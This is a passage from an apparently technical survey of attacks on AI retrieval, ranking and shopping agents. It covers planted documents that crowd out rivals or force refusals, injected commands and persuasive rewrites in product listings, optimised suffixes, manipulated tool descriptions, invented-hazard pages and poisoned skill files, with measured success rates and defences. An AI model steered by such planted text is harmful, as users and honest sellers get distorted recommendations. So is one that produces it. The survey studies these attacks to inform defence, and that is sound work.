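Studies disagree on how well it works to repeat the query in a planted document. Sung and colleagues used this method to get planted documents into the top ten for every query with a small modern embedding model. Chang and colleagues found that it got only about 20% of planted texts into the top five in one collection. The difference may be due to how much of the text resembles the query. Chang and colleagues' attack fragment was several sentences of unrelated commands, and the queries in that collection averaged 193 words, so a short prefix could repeat only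 a few of those words. A product description is already about the right subject, so a seller starts much closer to the query than an attacker who has to insert an unrelated command.

Production systems often split documents into chunks and retrieve those, while most attacks optimise a document as a whole, as *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) points out. The text written to trigger retrieval can then end up in a different chunk from the claim it was meant to deliver. The same paper presents an attack for chunked systems, so chunking is more an obstacle to existing attacks than a general defence.

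### Crowding out

A retriever scores each item separately, so, as in pointwise ranking, planted text can hurt a rival only by taking a place above it. (Under BM25 it can also shift the word counts slightly.) Suppose a competing toaster is at rank $r$ and a seller adds $m$ listings that all score higher. The competitor drops to rank $r+m$ and leaves the top k when

$$r+m>k.$$

If the retriever keeps ten items and the competitor is seventh, the seller needs four new listings ranked above it to push it to eleventh place. These also push out the items that were eighth, ninth and tenth. In general, if the retriever keeps $k$ items, removing the one at rank $r$ takes $k-r+1$ new listings, so removing the best match in this example would take ten. The attack works even if the ranker then puts all the new listings last, because the competitor is no longer in the candidate set.

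Sung and colleagues tested planted documents on the scientific abstracts, using a retriever that combined BM25 with an older embedding method. With no planted documents, at least one relevant document appeared in the top ten for 66.3% of queries. This fell to 64.7% with one planted document per query, 59.3% with three and 54.7% with five. Five documents made up only 0.1% of the collection. Instructions appended to the planted documents had almost no effect on this retriever's performance, so the displacement came from the query text copied into them.

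The losses are moderate because five planted documents can't push out any document that originally ranked in the top five. They did much more damage to the order within the top ten, where a standard score that gives more credit to relevant documents near the top fell from 0.465 to 0.183. If the system had passed only the top five documents to the model, and the planted ones had filled those places, the model would have read nothing else.

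A single planted document crowds out little else. In *CiteShade* (2026), one document written by a language model reached the top five for 97% of questions in a collection of about 500, but the genuine evidence typically still ranked first. The model answering the question then had to choose between the two.

The number of items someone can add therefore matters more than how well they are written. Unlike an applicant with one résumé, a seller can list the same toaster under several names, and anyone can publish as many pages as they like on the open web. A shop could limit $m$ directly by capping listings per seller, provided it can tell which accounts belong to the same seller.

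It's harder to filter such items by their text, because retrievers are supposed to reward documents that match the query, so a match is a poor sign of manipulation. Sung and colleagues tried rejecting documents that contained too many of the query's words. A threshold of 95% removed the documents that copied the whole query and did little harm on the scientific abstracts. In a medical collection, it cut the quality score on unpoisoned data from 0.267 to 0.134. Queries there averaged about two and a half meaningful words, so good documents often contained all of them. A threshold of 40% caught most documents that copied only four words, but it ruined retrieval in both collections. Reranking for variety did not keep planted documents out at all.

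### Making a system decline to answer

A planted document can also suppress information without displacing it. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call such a document a "blocker". The retriever returns it along with genuine documents, and the model then replies that it lacks the information or can't answer safely. The researchers suggest that a business owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary. The attack is hard to notice because models often refuse for ordinary reasons and a refusal contains no false statement to check.

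Every blocker began with the query, which was enough to get over 97% of them retrieved. Shafran and colleagues compared three methods of writing the rest of the text. Explicit commands to refuse stopped between 5% and 90% of the answers, depending on the model, the collection and the reason for refusal. Text written by another language model, mostly without commands, stopped between 1% and 53%. The third method replaced words in the blocker one at a time and kept replacements that moved the system's reply closer to a refusal. It used no commands and stopped between 28% and 73%.

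This search requires no knowledge of the models, but the attacker must know the exact query, edit his document repeatedly and see the system's reply each time. A hotel owner could do that with a public review assistant, but a job applicant could not with an employer's private screener.

The main experiment used six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all now old. A blocker made for one of them seldom worked on another, succeeding at most 19% of the time. When Shafran and colleagues ran the search directly on GPT-4o, it blocked one answer in ten. Text without commands can therefore suppress an answer, but these figures don't show how often it would work on a current system.

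Newer studies have refined the measurement and the attack. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the system could answer the query before the attack and retrieved the planted document. Leaving out the first condition inflated the success rate in all three of its collections, because the system couldn't answer some queries even without the attack. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) aims for "soft failure", an answer that doesn't openly refuse but is of little use. Its planted documents reached the top five for at least 94% of queries in every configuration tested. A vague answer should be even harder to recognize as an attack than a refusal, because the user may conclude that the question had no clear answer.

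### From the retriever to the recommendation

Yin and colleagues ran seven attacks through their product-search chain, including the command they appended to product texts. They tested the attacks once with BM25 and once with an embedding retriever, using 200 Amazon shopping queries for each. For every query, they edited the product that the ranker normally put tenth and, in a separate run, the one it put sixth. The generator received only the top five, so neither product would normally reach it.

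All seven attacks are labeled prompt injection, but only two consist of readable commands. Instruction override appends a fixed command. In TAP, a language model repeatedly rewrites an added passage based on the product's ranking, and the printed examples order the system to promote the product. CORE's printed examples contain no commands; they are step-by-step arguments (the "reason" version) and imitation customer reviews (the "review" version). The other three attacks (STS, SRP and RAF) use a white-box, gradient-based method to choose the tokens to add, and the resulting strings are neither ordinary commands nor ordinary arguments.

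The table gives the results for products normally in tenth place, averaged over the two retrievers. The last column shows how often the generator recommended the product when Yin and colleagues skipped retrieval but kept the ranker.

| Attack | Added text | Passed retrieval | Reached top five | Recommended | Recommended, retrieval skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | Command | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 43.5% |
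| TAP | Command | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 56.8% |
| CORE, review | Persuasion | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% | 55.0% |
| CORE, reason | Persuasion | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| SRP | Optimised string | 76.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| RAF | Optimised string | 76.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| STS | Optimised string | 71.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

On average, the retriever dropped a fifth of the edited products. It dropped the most products with the fixed command and the fewest with the persuasive rewrites, which stayed on the subject. CORE's "reason" version did better with retrieval than without it, because its texts repeat the shopper's query several times and the retriever ranks such texts higher.

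Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated the threat. Their averages support this for products in tenth place, where attacks succeeded 30.0% of the time without retrieval and 22.7% with it, but not for products in sixth place, where the rates were 32.9% and 33.1%. Both versions of CORE did better for sixth-place products with retrieval than without it, and the "reason" version got its product recommended 69.5% of the time. Skipping retrieval thus overstates the success of attacks that make a text less relevant to the query and can understate the success of those that make it more relevant.

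The gradient-based attacks ended at 2% or less for tenth-placed products, mainly because they worked poorly on this task. They did about as badly when retrieval was skipped, even though the attack program had the target model's weights.

Because a product in tenth place would not have reached the generator without the edit, the "Recommended" column is close to the average $\Delta_i$ of each edit when no defence is running. Yin and colleagues also tested whether Prompt Guard, a small Meta classifier for injected instructions, would have caught the edits. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught and reaches 100% only if both do. Prompt Guard scored 95.6% on the fixed command but 0.5% and 0.0% on the two versions of CORE. It also scored 0.0% on TAP, even though TAP's edits contain commands. Prompt Guard would therefore have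 barely changed CORE's success rates, and about half of CORE's edits to tenth-placed products would still have led to a recommendation. The ranker and generator were given only titles and product features, so a shop that also used ratings and sales might be harder to influence.

Yin and colleagues then trained Prompt Guard further on texts from 104 of the queries, half of them attacked. On new queries, its average F1 was 96.9% when half the texts were attacked. When only about one in ten was attacked, as in a ranker's list with a single manipulated product, F1 fell to 81.2% and about 29% of the alarms were false. From these figures, the guard seems to have flagged around 4% of unmanipulated products. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how common manipulation is. If one product in a thousand were manipulated, it would produce about 40 false alarms for every real one.

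The test was also easier than it looks. The queries were new, but the guard had trained on the same seven attacks, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect other methods. The honest examples were the products' original descriptions. Many honest sellers now use a language model to write theirs, and a guard that has learned to recognise CORE's polished sales prose might flag those too.

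## Ranking: how wording alone moves an item

CORE's texts moved well over half of the tenth-placed products into the ranker's top five without using commands. This worked because of how a language model produces a ranking.

### How a language model orders a list

In listwise ranking, the operator gives the model a prompt with an instruction, the user's request and the numbered items with their descriptions. The model replies by writing the items' names in order of preference. No separate step scores the items and sorts the scores. The model writes its answer piece by piece, and at each point it assigns every possible continuation a probability that depends on all the text so far. If $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ are the names in the order in which they appear, the probability of a ranking is

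$$P(\pi \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(\pi_j \mid \text{prompt}, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_{j-1}).$$

Suppose toasters A, B and C have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of being ranked first, and the model always writes the most likely name. If a sentence in B's description shifts slightly more than 0.025 of probability from A to B, B ranks first instead. Every probability the model assigns depends on the whole prompt, so the shift could also come from the wording of the request, another item's description or the order of the items.

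*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes pairwise ranking, where the model compares two items at a time and a sorting procedure combines the results. A seller's remark about a rival should do less damage there, because the model reads it next to that rival only once, when it compares the two.

The order of the items in the prompt has a large effect on their ranking. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini ten Amazon products and asked it to recommend the best five. They then moved a randomly chosen product to each position in the prompt. When the product was in first position, the answer mentioned it 2.77 places earlier on average. The gain was 1.78 places for second position and 0.67 for third, while products in the last few positions dropped by up to 0.80. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest gain was 1.61 places. Somewhat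 newer models have the same weakness. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) reports that in *ACES*, a test of shopping agents built on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the agents chose products from the top half of the display 77% of the time.

Applicants and sellers don't write the prompt, but they can influence where their items appear in it, because many systems list items in the order the retriever returned them. An edit that improves an item's match with the query then helps it twice, by getting it into the candidate set and by putting it near the top of the prompt. The operator can remove the advantage of position by ranking the same items several times in random orders and combining the results, though this takes more model calls. Shuffling doesn't remove an advantage that comes from the text itself. Most of the experiments below shuffle the items, so they measure the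 effect of wording.

### What persuades a model

In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested whether marketing phrases meant to sell things to people also work on models. They gave six models a list of ten fictitious coffee machines and a vague request for suggestions, changed one machine's description, and ran each version 100 times. $\Delta_i$ is the change in how often the model recommended that machine, measured with no defence running.

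Social proof, meaning a claim that many other people have bought or liked the product, worked best. A single sentence of this kind, written by a marketing expert and containing no command, raised the recommendation rate by an average of 22 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. These averages include only the machines whose rate changed significantly, which was six to ten of the ten.

Other phrases backfired. Describing a machine as exclusive cut its rate by 24 to 30 points, and claiming that stock was running out usually lowered it too. Appeals to authority raised the rate under three models, lowered it under two and had no significant effect under the sixth. In each case they affected only a few machines.

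Claiming a discount often raised a machine's recommendation rate more than actually cutting its price. Filandrianos and colleagues compared halving the price with keeping it the same and adding a discount claim to the description. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, halving the price raised the recommendation rate by about 1 point, while the claim raised it by 37. The claim also had a larger effect with four of the other five models and an equal effect with the last. The averages cover different machines, so the exact gaps mean little, but recommendations that took value for money into account would not show this pattern.

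Reasoning before answering didn't help much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still susceptible to social proof in thinking mode. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) describes a similar case with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 first chose the best of several products for its construction and thermal properties. After the researchers added made-up popularity labels such as "Amazon's Choice" to a worse product, the model treated the labels as signs of quality and switched to that product. Filandrianos and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to consider only product features and the user's request, but social proof still raised recommendation rates by 13 to 38 points.

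These effects were smaller in more realistic conditions. On real Amazon listings, which are longer and already full of sales language, social proof significantly raised recommendation rates for fewer products. For three laptops, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates from 12%, 2% and 12% to 30%, 13% and 32%. In preliminary tests where the request included a price limit, the models mostly sorted by price and gave little weight to anything else. This fits Louck and colleagues' condition that a text must bear on the criterion the agent is using. A request like "I'm looking for a toaster" doesn't specify a criterion, so the sellers' descriptions can supply one.

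It's less clear whether decoys work. In consumer psychology, a decoy is an extra option that is clearly worse than one product but not clearly worse than its competitor, which makes the first product look better. A seller could create one by listing an overpriced version of their own toaster. Filandrianos and colleagues instead wrote the decoy comparison into the product's own description, and the direction of the effect varied by model. These results don't support a decoy effect from wording, and they don't show what adding a listing would do.

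### Three ways to find the words

An attacker who doesn't want to rely on marketing lore can look for effective wording in three ways, each requiring different access to the ranker.

The first uses the ranker's weights. In RAF, the method of Xing and colleagues, a program adds a suffix to the product description one token at a time. Let $y_1, \dots, y_m$ be the tokens of the product's name. The program tries to minimise

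$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with that name. Trying every token in the vocabulary would take too long. Instead, the program uses the gradient, which can be computed from the weights and estimates how $L$ would change for each possible token. It shortlists the most promising tokens, calculates the exact loss for each of them, and picks one. A second term penalises tokens that the model finds improbable, to keep the suffix readable. STS, an earlier method, optimises the rank alone and tends to produce gibberish. StealthRank, which appeared as SRP in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, balances rank against fluency and avoids obvious promotional words.

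The second way needs only the ranker's replies, so the attacker doesn't have to know why a passage works. In TAP, an attacking model proposes a few passages to append to the description. The program tests each one on the ranker, shows the attacking model the best ones with their scores, and asks for variations.

The third way needs no access. A language model rewrites the description in a way the seller hopes will raise its ranking, such as by using a more authoritative tone or adding statistics, quotations or references. Researchers call this "white-hat" optimisation, but that label is too favourable because the additions may be false. A model told to add statistics to a two-sentence description of a toaster has no source for them, so it will probably make some up unless the seller supplies real figures.

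### Rank gains in GEO-Bench

Until recently, researchers tested each method with its own data, prompt and measure of success, so nobody could say which was strongest. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods the same way: three that use model weights, TAP, a "zero-shot" method in which a model writes one persuasive passage without feedback, and ten rewriting styles. They used 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, and made every item the target in turn, for a total of 729 targets. They ran each ranker on each list in ten random orders, with and without the edit, and took the target's median rank.

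Their main measure is the *normalized rank gain*. For a list of $L$ items, with $r_b$ the target's rank before the edit and $r_a$ its rank after,

$$\text{NRG} = \frac{r_b - r_a}{L - 1}.$$

An item that climbs from eighth to third in a list of ten has a gain of $(8-3)/9 \approx 0.56$. Moving from last to first gives 1, no movement gives 0, and a fall gives a negative number.

The table shows results for the main ranker, Llama-3.1-8B, and the gains on GPT-4o-mini for comparison. The "Places" column converts the average gain into places in a list of ten.

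| Method | Access to the ranker | Gain | Places | Moved to first | Gain on GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Its replies | 0.179 | 1.6 | 24% | 0.096 |
| Content Improvement (rewrite) | None | 0.125 | 1.1 | 22% | 0.082 |
| Quotes (rewrite) | None | 0.105 | 0.9 | 15% | 0.071 |
| Authoritative (rewrite) | None | 0.083 | 0.7 | 9% | 0.048 |
| Zero-shot passage | None | 0.053 | 0.5 | 7% | 0.053 |
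| StealthRank | Weights | 0.031 | 0.3 | 10% | 0.034 |
| RAF | Weights | 0.026 | 0.2 | 6% | 0.013 |
| STS (30 targets only) | Weights | 0.013 | 0.1 | 0% | −0.002 |

The average gain of 1.6 places combines large jumps with many cases where little happened. For a shopper who buys whatever the agent puts first, reaching first place matters most. Without any edit, 9% of targets ranked first, compared with 32% with TAP and 31% with Content Improvement, a rewrite that combines several styles. If the agent passes on only its first choice, the average $\Delta_i$ is therefore about 0.23 for TAP and 0.22 for a rewrite by someone who has never seen the ranker. TAP's lead over Content Improvement in rank gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

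The two strongest methods rely mainly on persuasion. Nimase and colleagues print a TAP passage that reads like ordinary advertising copy, whereas the printed TAP examples in Yin and colleagues' experiment were commands. The search keeps whatever works, so a method's name doesn't tell a defender which kind of text to expect. StealthRank's printed suffix is garbled and ends in a direct instruction, and it was among the least effective. (Filters that Nimase and colleagues tried also missed many of the better rewrites.)

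Feedback from the ranker made a large difference. TAP, which uses this feedback, gained more than three times as much as the zero-shot method with the same attacking model. A larger attacking model did not improve either method.

Access to the weights helped little in this comparison, but the methods also differed in which prompts they used. TAP tested its passages on the ranker with the actual ranking prompt, while the weight-based methods optimised their suffixes under their own prompts. Those suffixes appear to be tuned to one exact prompt and to lose their effect when it changes. Nimase and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with both the weights and the prompt might do better. Their result therefore applies when the operator's prompt is secret, as it usually is for outsiders.

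### The same texts, a fifth of the gain

Nimase and colleagues also scored a set of texts from StealthRank's own software with two different tests. The average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's evaluation script but 0.05 with the shared test. On one collection of products, the average gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03.

The texts and the model were identical, so the difference comes from how the two scripts prompt the model and measure the result. StealthRank's script wrapped the prompt in a chat template for Llama 2, an older model. A chat template is the formatting that marks where the user's message begins and ends, and using the wrong one gives a model input unlike its training data. The scripts also formatted the product list and worded the request differently, and only the shared test took a median over ten orders. Nimase and colleagues didn't vary these factors one at a time, so it's unknown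 how much each contributed.

Something similar may explain the results for RAF. Xing and colleagues tested it on lists of ten products with Llama-3.1-8B, and the promoted products ranked 3.3 to 4.4 on average, depending on the category. They assume a rank of 5.5, the middle of the list, without an edit. The gain would then be roughly 0.2, ten times what Nimase and colleagues measured for RAF with the same model and product collection.

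These discrepancies are a reason to distrust any single figure for how far wording moves an item. Even within GEO-Bench, TAP gained 0.32 on one collection and 0.05 on another. The order of the methods is more stable. When Nimase and colleagues reran the edited texts on the other three language models, the models' orderings of the methods correlated at 0.84 to 0.94.

All four of these models date from 2024. Three are open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the fourth, GPT-4o-mini, was a budget model even then. It was also the hardest to influence, with no method gaining more than 0.099. Filandrianos and colleagues found no clear relation between size and susceptibility across three Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so GPT-4o-mini's result may not mean that stronger models resist better. GEO-Bench is better evidence about which kinds of edit work than about how well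 they would work on a current ranker.

Nimase and colleagues also tested a cross-encoder, a smaller pointwise ranker that scores each item's relevance to the query separately. Adding quotations raised an item's rank on every language model but lowered it on the cross-encoder (−0.103). Placing a summary at the start of the description gained 0.288, the most of any method, probably because the summary repeated the type of product the user had asked for. So this kind of ranker can also be manipulated, but more by text that matches the query than by text that impresses. An operator who used both a language model and a cross-encoder, and checked the items they ranked differently, would have some warning of text written to impress.

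### Why another benchmark found almost nothing

Puerto and colleagues tested nearly the same rewriting styles in *C-SEO Bench* and concluded that they mostly don't work. Of 54 combinations of style and subject area, only three produced a significant improvement on GPT-4o-mini. Adding a summary raised retail products by 0.36 places and video games by 0.24, and Content Improvement raised retail products by 0.18. None of the styles worked for question answering. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, no style helped significantly, and all of them slightly lowered the rank of retail products.

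GEO-Bench's figure for Content Improvement on GPT-4o-mini corresponds to about 0.7 places, four times as much as *C-SEO Bench* found for retail products. Differences between the tests could explain this. *C-SEO Bench* used real shoppers' queries, which were often specific, and the original product listings. GEO-Bench used the request "I am looking for a" followed by the product type, and most of its descriptions were short. Filandrianos and colleagues also found smaller effects with longer descriptions, and their preliminary tests suggest that specific requests reduce the effect too. If so, wording would affect a candidate's rank less when a recruiter gives the agent precise requirements than when the recruiter asks for "strong candidates".

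The small averages in *C-SEO Bench* also obscure many changes in individual rankings. The added summary left 61% of retail products where they were, raised 26% and lowered 13%. A seller who adds it without checking the result gains little on average, but one who can see the result and undo the edit if it hurts keeps the gains and avoids the losses, which is the simplest form of TAP's method.

### When every seller optimises

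In most experiments, one seller edits a description while the rest do nothing. Puerto and colleagues also varied how many of ten competing sellers used the same rewriting method, from one to all ten. The average gain for sellers using the method shrank steadily as more adopted it, and approached zero when all ten did.

The end point is a matter of arithmetic. As with places on a shortlist, the gains and losses in rank add up to zero. Let a share $\alpha$ of the items use the method and gain $g$ places each on average. The remaining items then lose on average

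$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, g.$$

When one seller in ten gains 0.36 places, the other nine lose 0.04 each and probably don't notice. If half the sellers take part and gain 0.2 places each, the other half lose as much. Sellers who would rather leave their descriptions alone face growing pressure to join in, and so do job applicants. Puerto and colleagues cite earlier work by Nestaas and colleagues, which found that outright attacks put sellers in a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if nobody had attacked.

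A ranking can get worse even when the average gain is zero, because some sellers may gain more from optimisation than others. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated repeated optimisation of a whole collection of documents. In each of 20 rounds, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query. A program then compared the top tenth with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and the number of statistics, and picked the five that best predicted a high rank. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the remaining documents to resemble the top tenth on those features, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. Claude Haiku 4.5 periodically rated the documents' accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

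Gao and colleagues tracked the correlation between a document's resemblance to the winners and its rated quality. It fell in all six subject areas, by an average of 0.068, with drops of 0.018 for books and as much as 0.107 for web pages. For retail products, it fell from 0.110 to 0.063. When the program imitated randomly chosen features instead, the correlation barely changed for retail products and debates, and it fell much less for news, so rewriting alone doesn't account for the drop.

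The correlation was weak from the start. Quality didn't generally decline, and for retail products it rose, but the winning features became a less reliable sign of it. An audit found made-up content in only 3.4% of the rewrites. The simulation gives sellers unusually clear information about what wins and never updates the ranker, while a real operator could change it. Still, the simulation suggests that a ranker can become less informative even when nearly every seller is honest.

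### Tools as items

An agent that needs a weather forecast may have several weather tools to choose from. It chooses by reading their names and descriptions, which the tools' developers write. When choosing a tool, the agent typically picks one rather than ranking them all, so the attack's success depends on how often the agent picks the attacker's tool.

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) set up ten tasks with five suitable tools each, so an agent with no preference would give each tool about 20% of its calls. In each of ten rounds, an attacking model saw all the descriptions and how often the agent had called its tool, then rewrote that tool's name and description. The researchers told it to use subjective wording, slanted factual claims and implicit comparisons with competitors, while keeping the text plausible. This is guided search applied to tools, using persuasion rather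 than commands. In the best round, the average selection rate rose to 34% with Llama 3.1, 46% with Qwen 2.5, 49% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 51% with Grok 3 Mini, 74% with gpt-oss-20B and 82% with DeepSeek's chat model.

For comparison, Sneh and colleagues added the same text to every tool they tested. The text was an instruction to call the tool whenever possible, along with claims that the tool was popular and reliable. It did better on five of the six models, averaging 65% to ToolTweak's 56%. Because the text mixes an instruction with claims, the experiment doesn't show how much each part contributed. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested a similar sentence, combining praise for the tool with an instruction to call it. With GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a tool with this sentence received more than seven times as many calls as an identical tool without it. A filter for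 commands might catch both texts, but not ToolTweak's edits.

ToolHijacker, by Shi and colleagues (2025), targets agents that first retrieve a few tools from a large collection and then choose among them. Sneh and colleagues call it prompt injection, which suggests that it uses instructions, although that term has also been applied to texts without any. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) describes a newer attack that starts from a legitimate tool's description and refines it using replies from a stand-in agent, so the attacker doesn't have to query the real one. It succeeded in up to 92% of cases. People in a user study couldn't distinguish its descriptions from legitimate ones, so the descriptions probably didn't contain blatant commands.

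Tool descriptions also create a problem for designs such as the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL, which keep untrusted text away from the privileged model. That model has to know which tools exist to write a plan, so it reads their descriptions. If the descriptions come from an open marketplace, whoever wrote them can influence the plan before the agent has read any of the data that the design isolates. An operator can avoid this by choosing the tools in advance or writing the descriptions itself, if there are few enough tools for someone to check.

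## Changing the criteria by which an agent compares items

A seller can rewrite his toaster's description to make the toaster look better by the agent's existing standards, or he can try to change those standards. If he succeeds in changing them, the ranking changes even though every description of browning, price and durability stays the same.

A simple formula shows the difference. Suppose the agent gives item $c$ the score

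$$g(c)=\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(c),$$

where $\phi_j(c)$ is how well the item seems to do on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Finger on the Scale*, use a formula like this as a rough description of how a model behaves, not as something it actually computes. Say toaster A scores 8 for even browning and 6 for price, toaster B scores 6 and 7, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. A wins by 7.2 to 6.4. Persuasive wording in B's listing would raise one of B's own scores. But B also wins if the weight on price rises above two thirds, or if the agent takes up a new criterion that favours B. With a weight of 0.2 on the new criterion (and the old weights scaled down to make room), a score of 9 for B and 4 for A would put B ahead by 6.9 to 6.6.

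*C3H* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "criteria hijacking", which can be misleading here, for an attack that edits one item to fit the criteria better and leaves the criteria unchanged. The attack program uses public image and text models to predict which phrase in a listing will count most once the recommender has compressed the text and picture. It moves that phrase to the front, deletes filler words, and may crop or brighten the picture. It adds no words, and therefore no instructions. In one test on a small recommender, nine items that had not appeared in any test user's top 20 appeared there for 27% of users after the attack. Fifteen other attack methods reached 15% to 20% of users with the same items, so much of the gain may come from making any change to the item. With 14 beauty products, the attack reached only 3% to 6% of users.

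A real change of criteria also bypasses isolated scoring, which otherwise limits an applicant to taking one place on the shortlist. Because the criteria apply to every applicant, changing them could replace the whole shortlist even if the model never reads two résumés together. Isolated scoring therefore protects against this only if the operator sets the criteria before the agent reads anything an outsider wrote.

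### A true disclaimer and a planted warning

Davidson and colleagues add a criterion by inventing a hazard. The seller makes up a term that sounds right for the category, such as "blizyester" for clothing, and truthfully states in his listing that the product doesn't contain it. He also publishes web pages that link blizyester to serious harm. An agent comparing products sees the unfamiliar word, searches for it and finds the seller's pages, since nobody else uses the word. After reading the health warning, the agent ranks his product higher relative to its rivals because it is the only one that claims to be free of blizyester.

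The rival products don't contain blizyester either, but their listings don't mention this. The planted texts state that products without such a disclaimer may still contain it, so the omission now counts against the rivals.

The attack relies on three behaviors that developers want in a model: accepting that there are things newer than its training data, being cautious about possible harm, and giving a clear recommendation. Neither the listing nor the planted text contains a command. Davidson and colleagues chose invented terms because a model has already learned about real ones. Convincing it that a familiar, harmless ingredient is dangerous would be hard, and a listing that described a product as free of mercury would look odd.

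They tested the attack on beauty products, supplements, job postings and holiday rentals, with 100 real listings of each kind. In each trial, a model ranked seven listings, and the middle one carried the disclaimer. Each model ran 250 trials for each kind of listing, combining five invented terms, five planted texts and ten draws of listings. They mainly measured how often the listing with the disclaimer ranked in the top two, which would happen 29% of the time if the order were random.

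The table gives this rate averaged over the models. In the last column, the planted text was part of the user's own message, ahead of the listings. A seller can't put text there, so Davidson and colleagues treat that condition as an upper bound.

| Listings | Disclaimer alone | Planted text as search result | Planted text in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
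| Job postings | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Holiday rentals | 41% | 46% | 71% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |

The disclaimer alone had no significant effect on most models in most domains. (The figures for the disclaimer alone have margins of error of 6 or 7 points, so the gaps between the first two columns are approximate.) A seller therefore risks little if the agent can't search or if its search finds nothing, although in the second case GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 ranked the beauty product somewhat lower.

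Results varied widely between models. Search results steered Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in most domains. With GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, the two Grok models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the product tended to do no better than without the attack, and sometimes did worse. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the same text worked less well as a search result because models are trained to give less weight to tool results than to the user's message. This training is meant to stop models from following injected instructions. If Davidson and colleagues are right, it also weakens some attacks that contain no instructions, though not on every model.

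A separate test measured whether agents would look up the invented term unprompted. Stronger models did so more often than weaker ones from the same developer, and the Claude models did so consistently in every domain. So the models most steered by search results were also among the most likely to search. These rates may be too low because each agent could make only one search. But one prompt included an instruction to take whatever steps were needed to be confident about the ingredients, which encourages searching.

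Davidson and colleagues used a simulated search tool that answered a fixed query with the prepared text, and never planted a page on the web. The experiment therefore shows that some models search for the term and respond to the text, but it doesn't measure how often a real search engine would return the seller's page. An agent built on the map-reduce pattern should resist this version of the attack, because the isolated call that reads the listing can't look anything up.

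Neither more reasoning effort nor the ability to recognise a fake protected the models. When Davidson and colleagues asked directly, nearly every model identified the planted text as fabricated in at least 98% of trials. But while ranking, even Claude Opus 4.8 called it manipulation in at most 10% of its explanations in any domain. In one case it described the text as fabricated and promoted the product anyway.

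One remedy is to have the agent check whether an unfamiliar term is real before using it, but this is harder than the direct questions suggest. Davidson and colleagues had the models rate how real various terms seemed, including genuine ingredients and laws that became public only after the models' training. The models rated these genuine terms above invented ones in only 56% to 71% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A model that distrusted every unfamiliar term would also reject real safety warnings about new substances.

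Platform rules don't cover the attack either. Davidson and colleagues examined the listing policies of 15 platforms, using Claude Opus 4.8 and spot checks by hand. All 15 required sellers to describe their own offers truthfully, but none prohibited content designed to steer an AI agent. Some banned hidden text and keyword stuffing, but those bans don't cover the disclaimer, which is visible and appears only once. Davidson and colleagues recommend a rule against content designed to steer agents, but admit that a platform could enforce it only through spot checks.

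### A shared file that sets the criteria

An attacker can change the criteria more directly by writing the agent's guidelines. Many agents load "skills", reusable files with instructions on how to do a kind of task, which tools to use and what the answer should look like, often with examples. Anyone can publish one. In Li and colleagues' SkillShift attack, a publisher adds a section to an otherwise ordinary skill for comparing products. The user's request, the products, their descriptions and their order stay the same.

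The added section contains general principles, rules for particular kinds of request, tie-breakers and worked examples. It may name the target only in the examples, and it may not order the agent to choose the target or refer to an item's position in the list. GPT-5.5 proposed changes to the section, and a program tested them on an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, using only the agent's final choices. The program kept the version that made the agent choose the target most often, then shortened it.

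Li and colleagues compared the altered skills with clean ones on two tasks, with 50 requests per task and three runs per request. In the shopping task, the target was the sports brand Li-Ning. The agent chose it in 37% of runs with the clean skill and 81% with the altered one. In the other task, the agent chose among five Python packages for handling tables of data. It never chose the target, polars, with the clean skill, but chose it in 63% of runs with the altered one. The gains persisted on the 20 requests in each task that the search hadn't used. On five other models, the same altered files raised the target's rate by 20 to 51 percentage points in shopping and by 53 to 100 in package choice.

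The criteria may not account for all of this effect. Removing the examples, the only place where the target's name could appear, lowered the target's rate by 28 points in shopping and 33 in package choice. Removing the framing about which product suits which task lowered it by 30 points in shopping, so the guidelines mattered too. Merely mentioning the target's name had little effect in either task.

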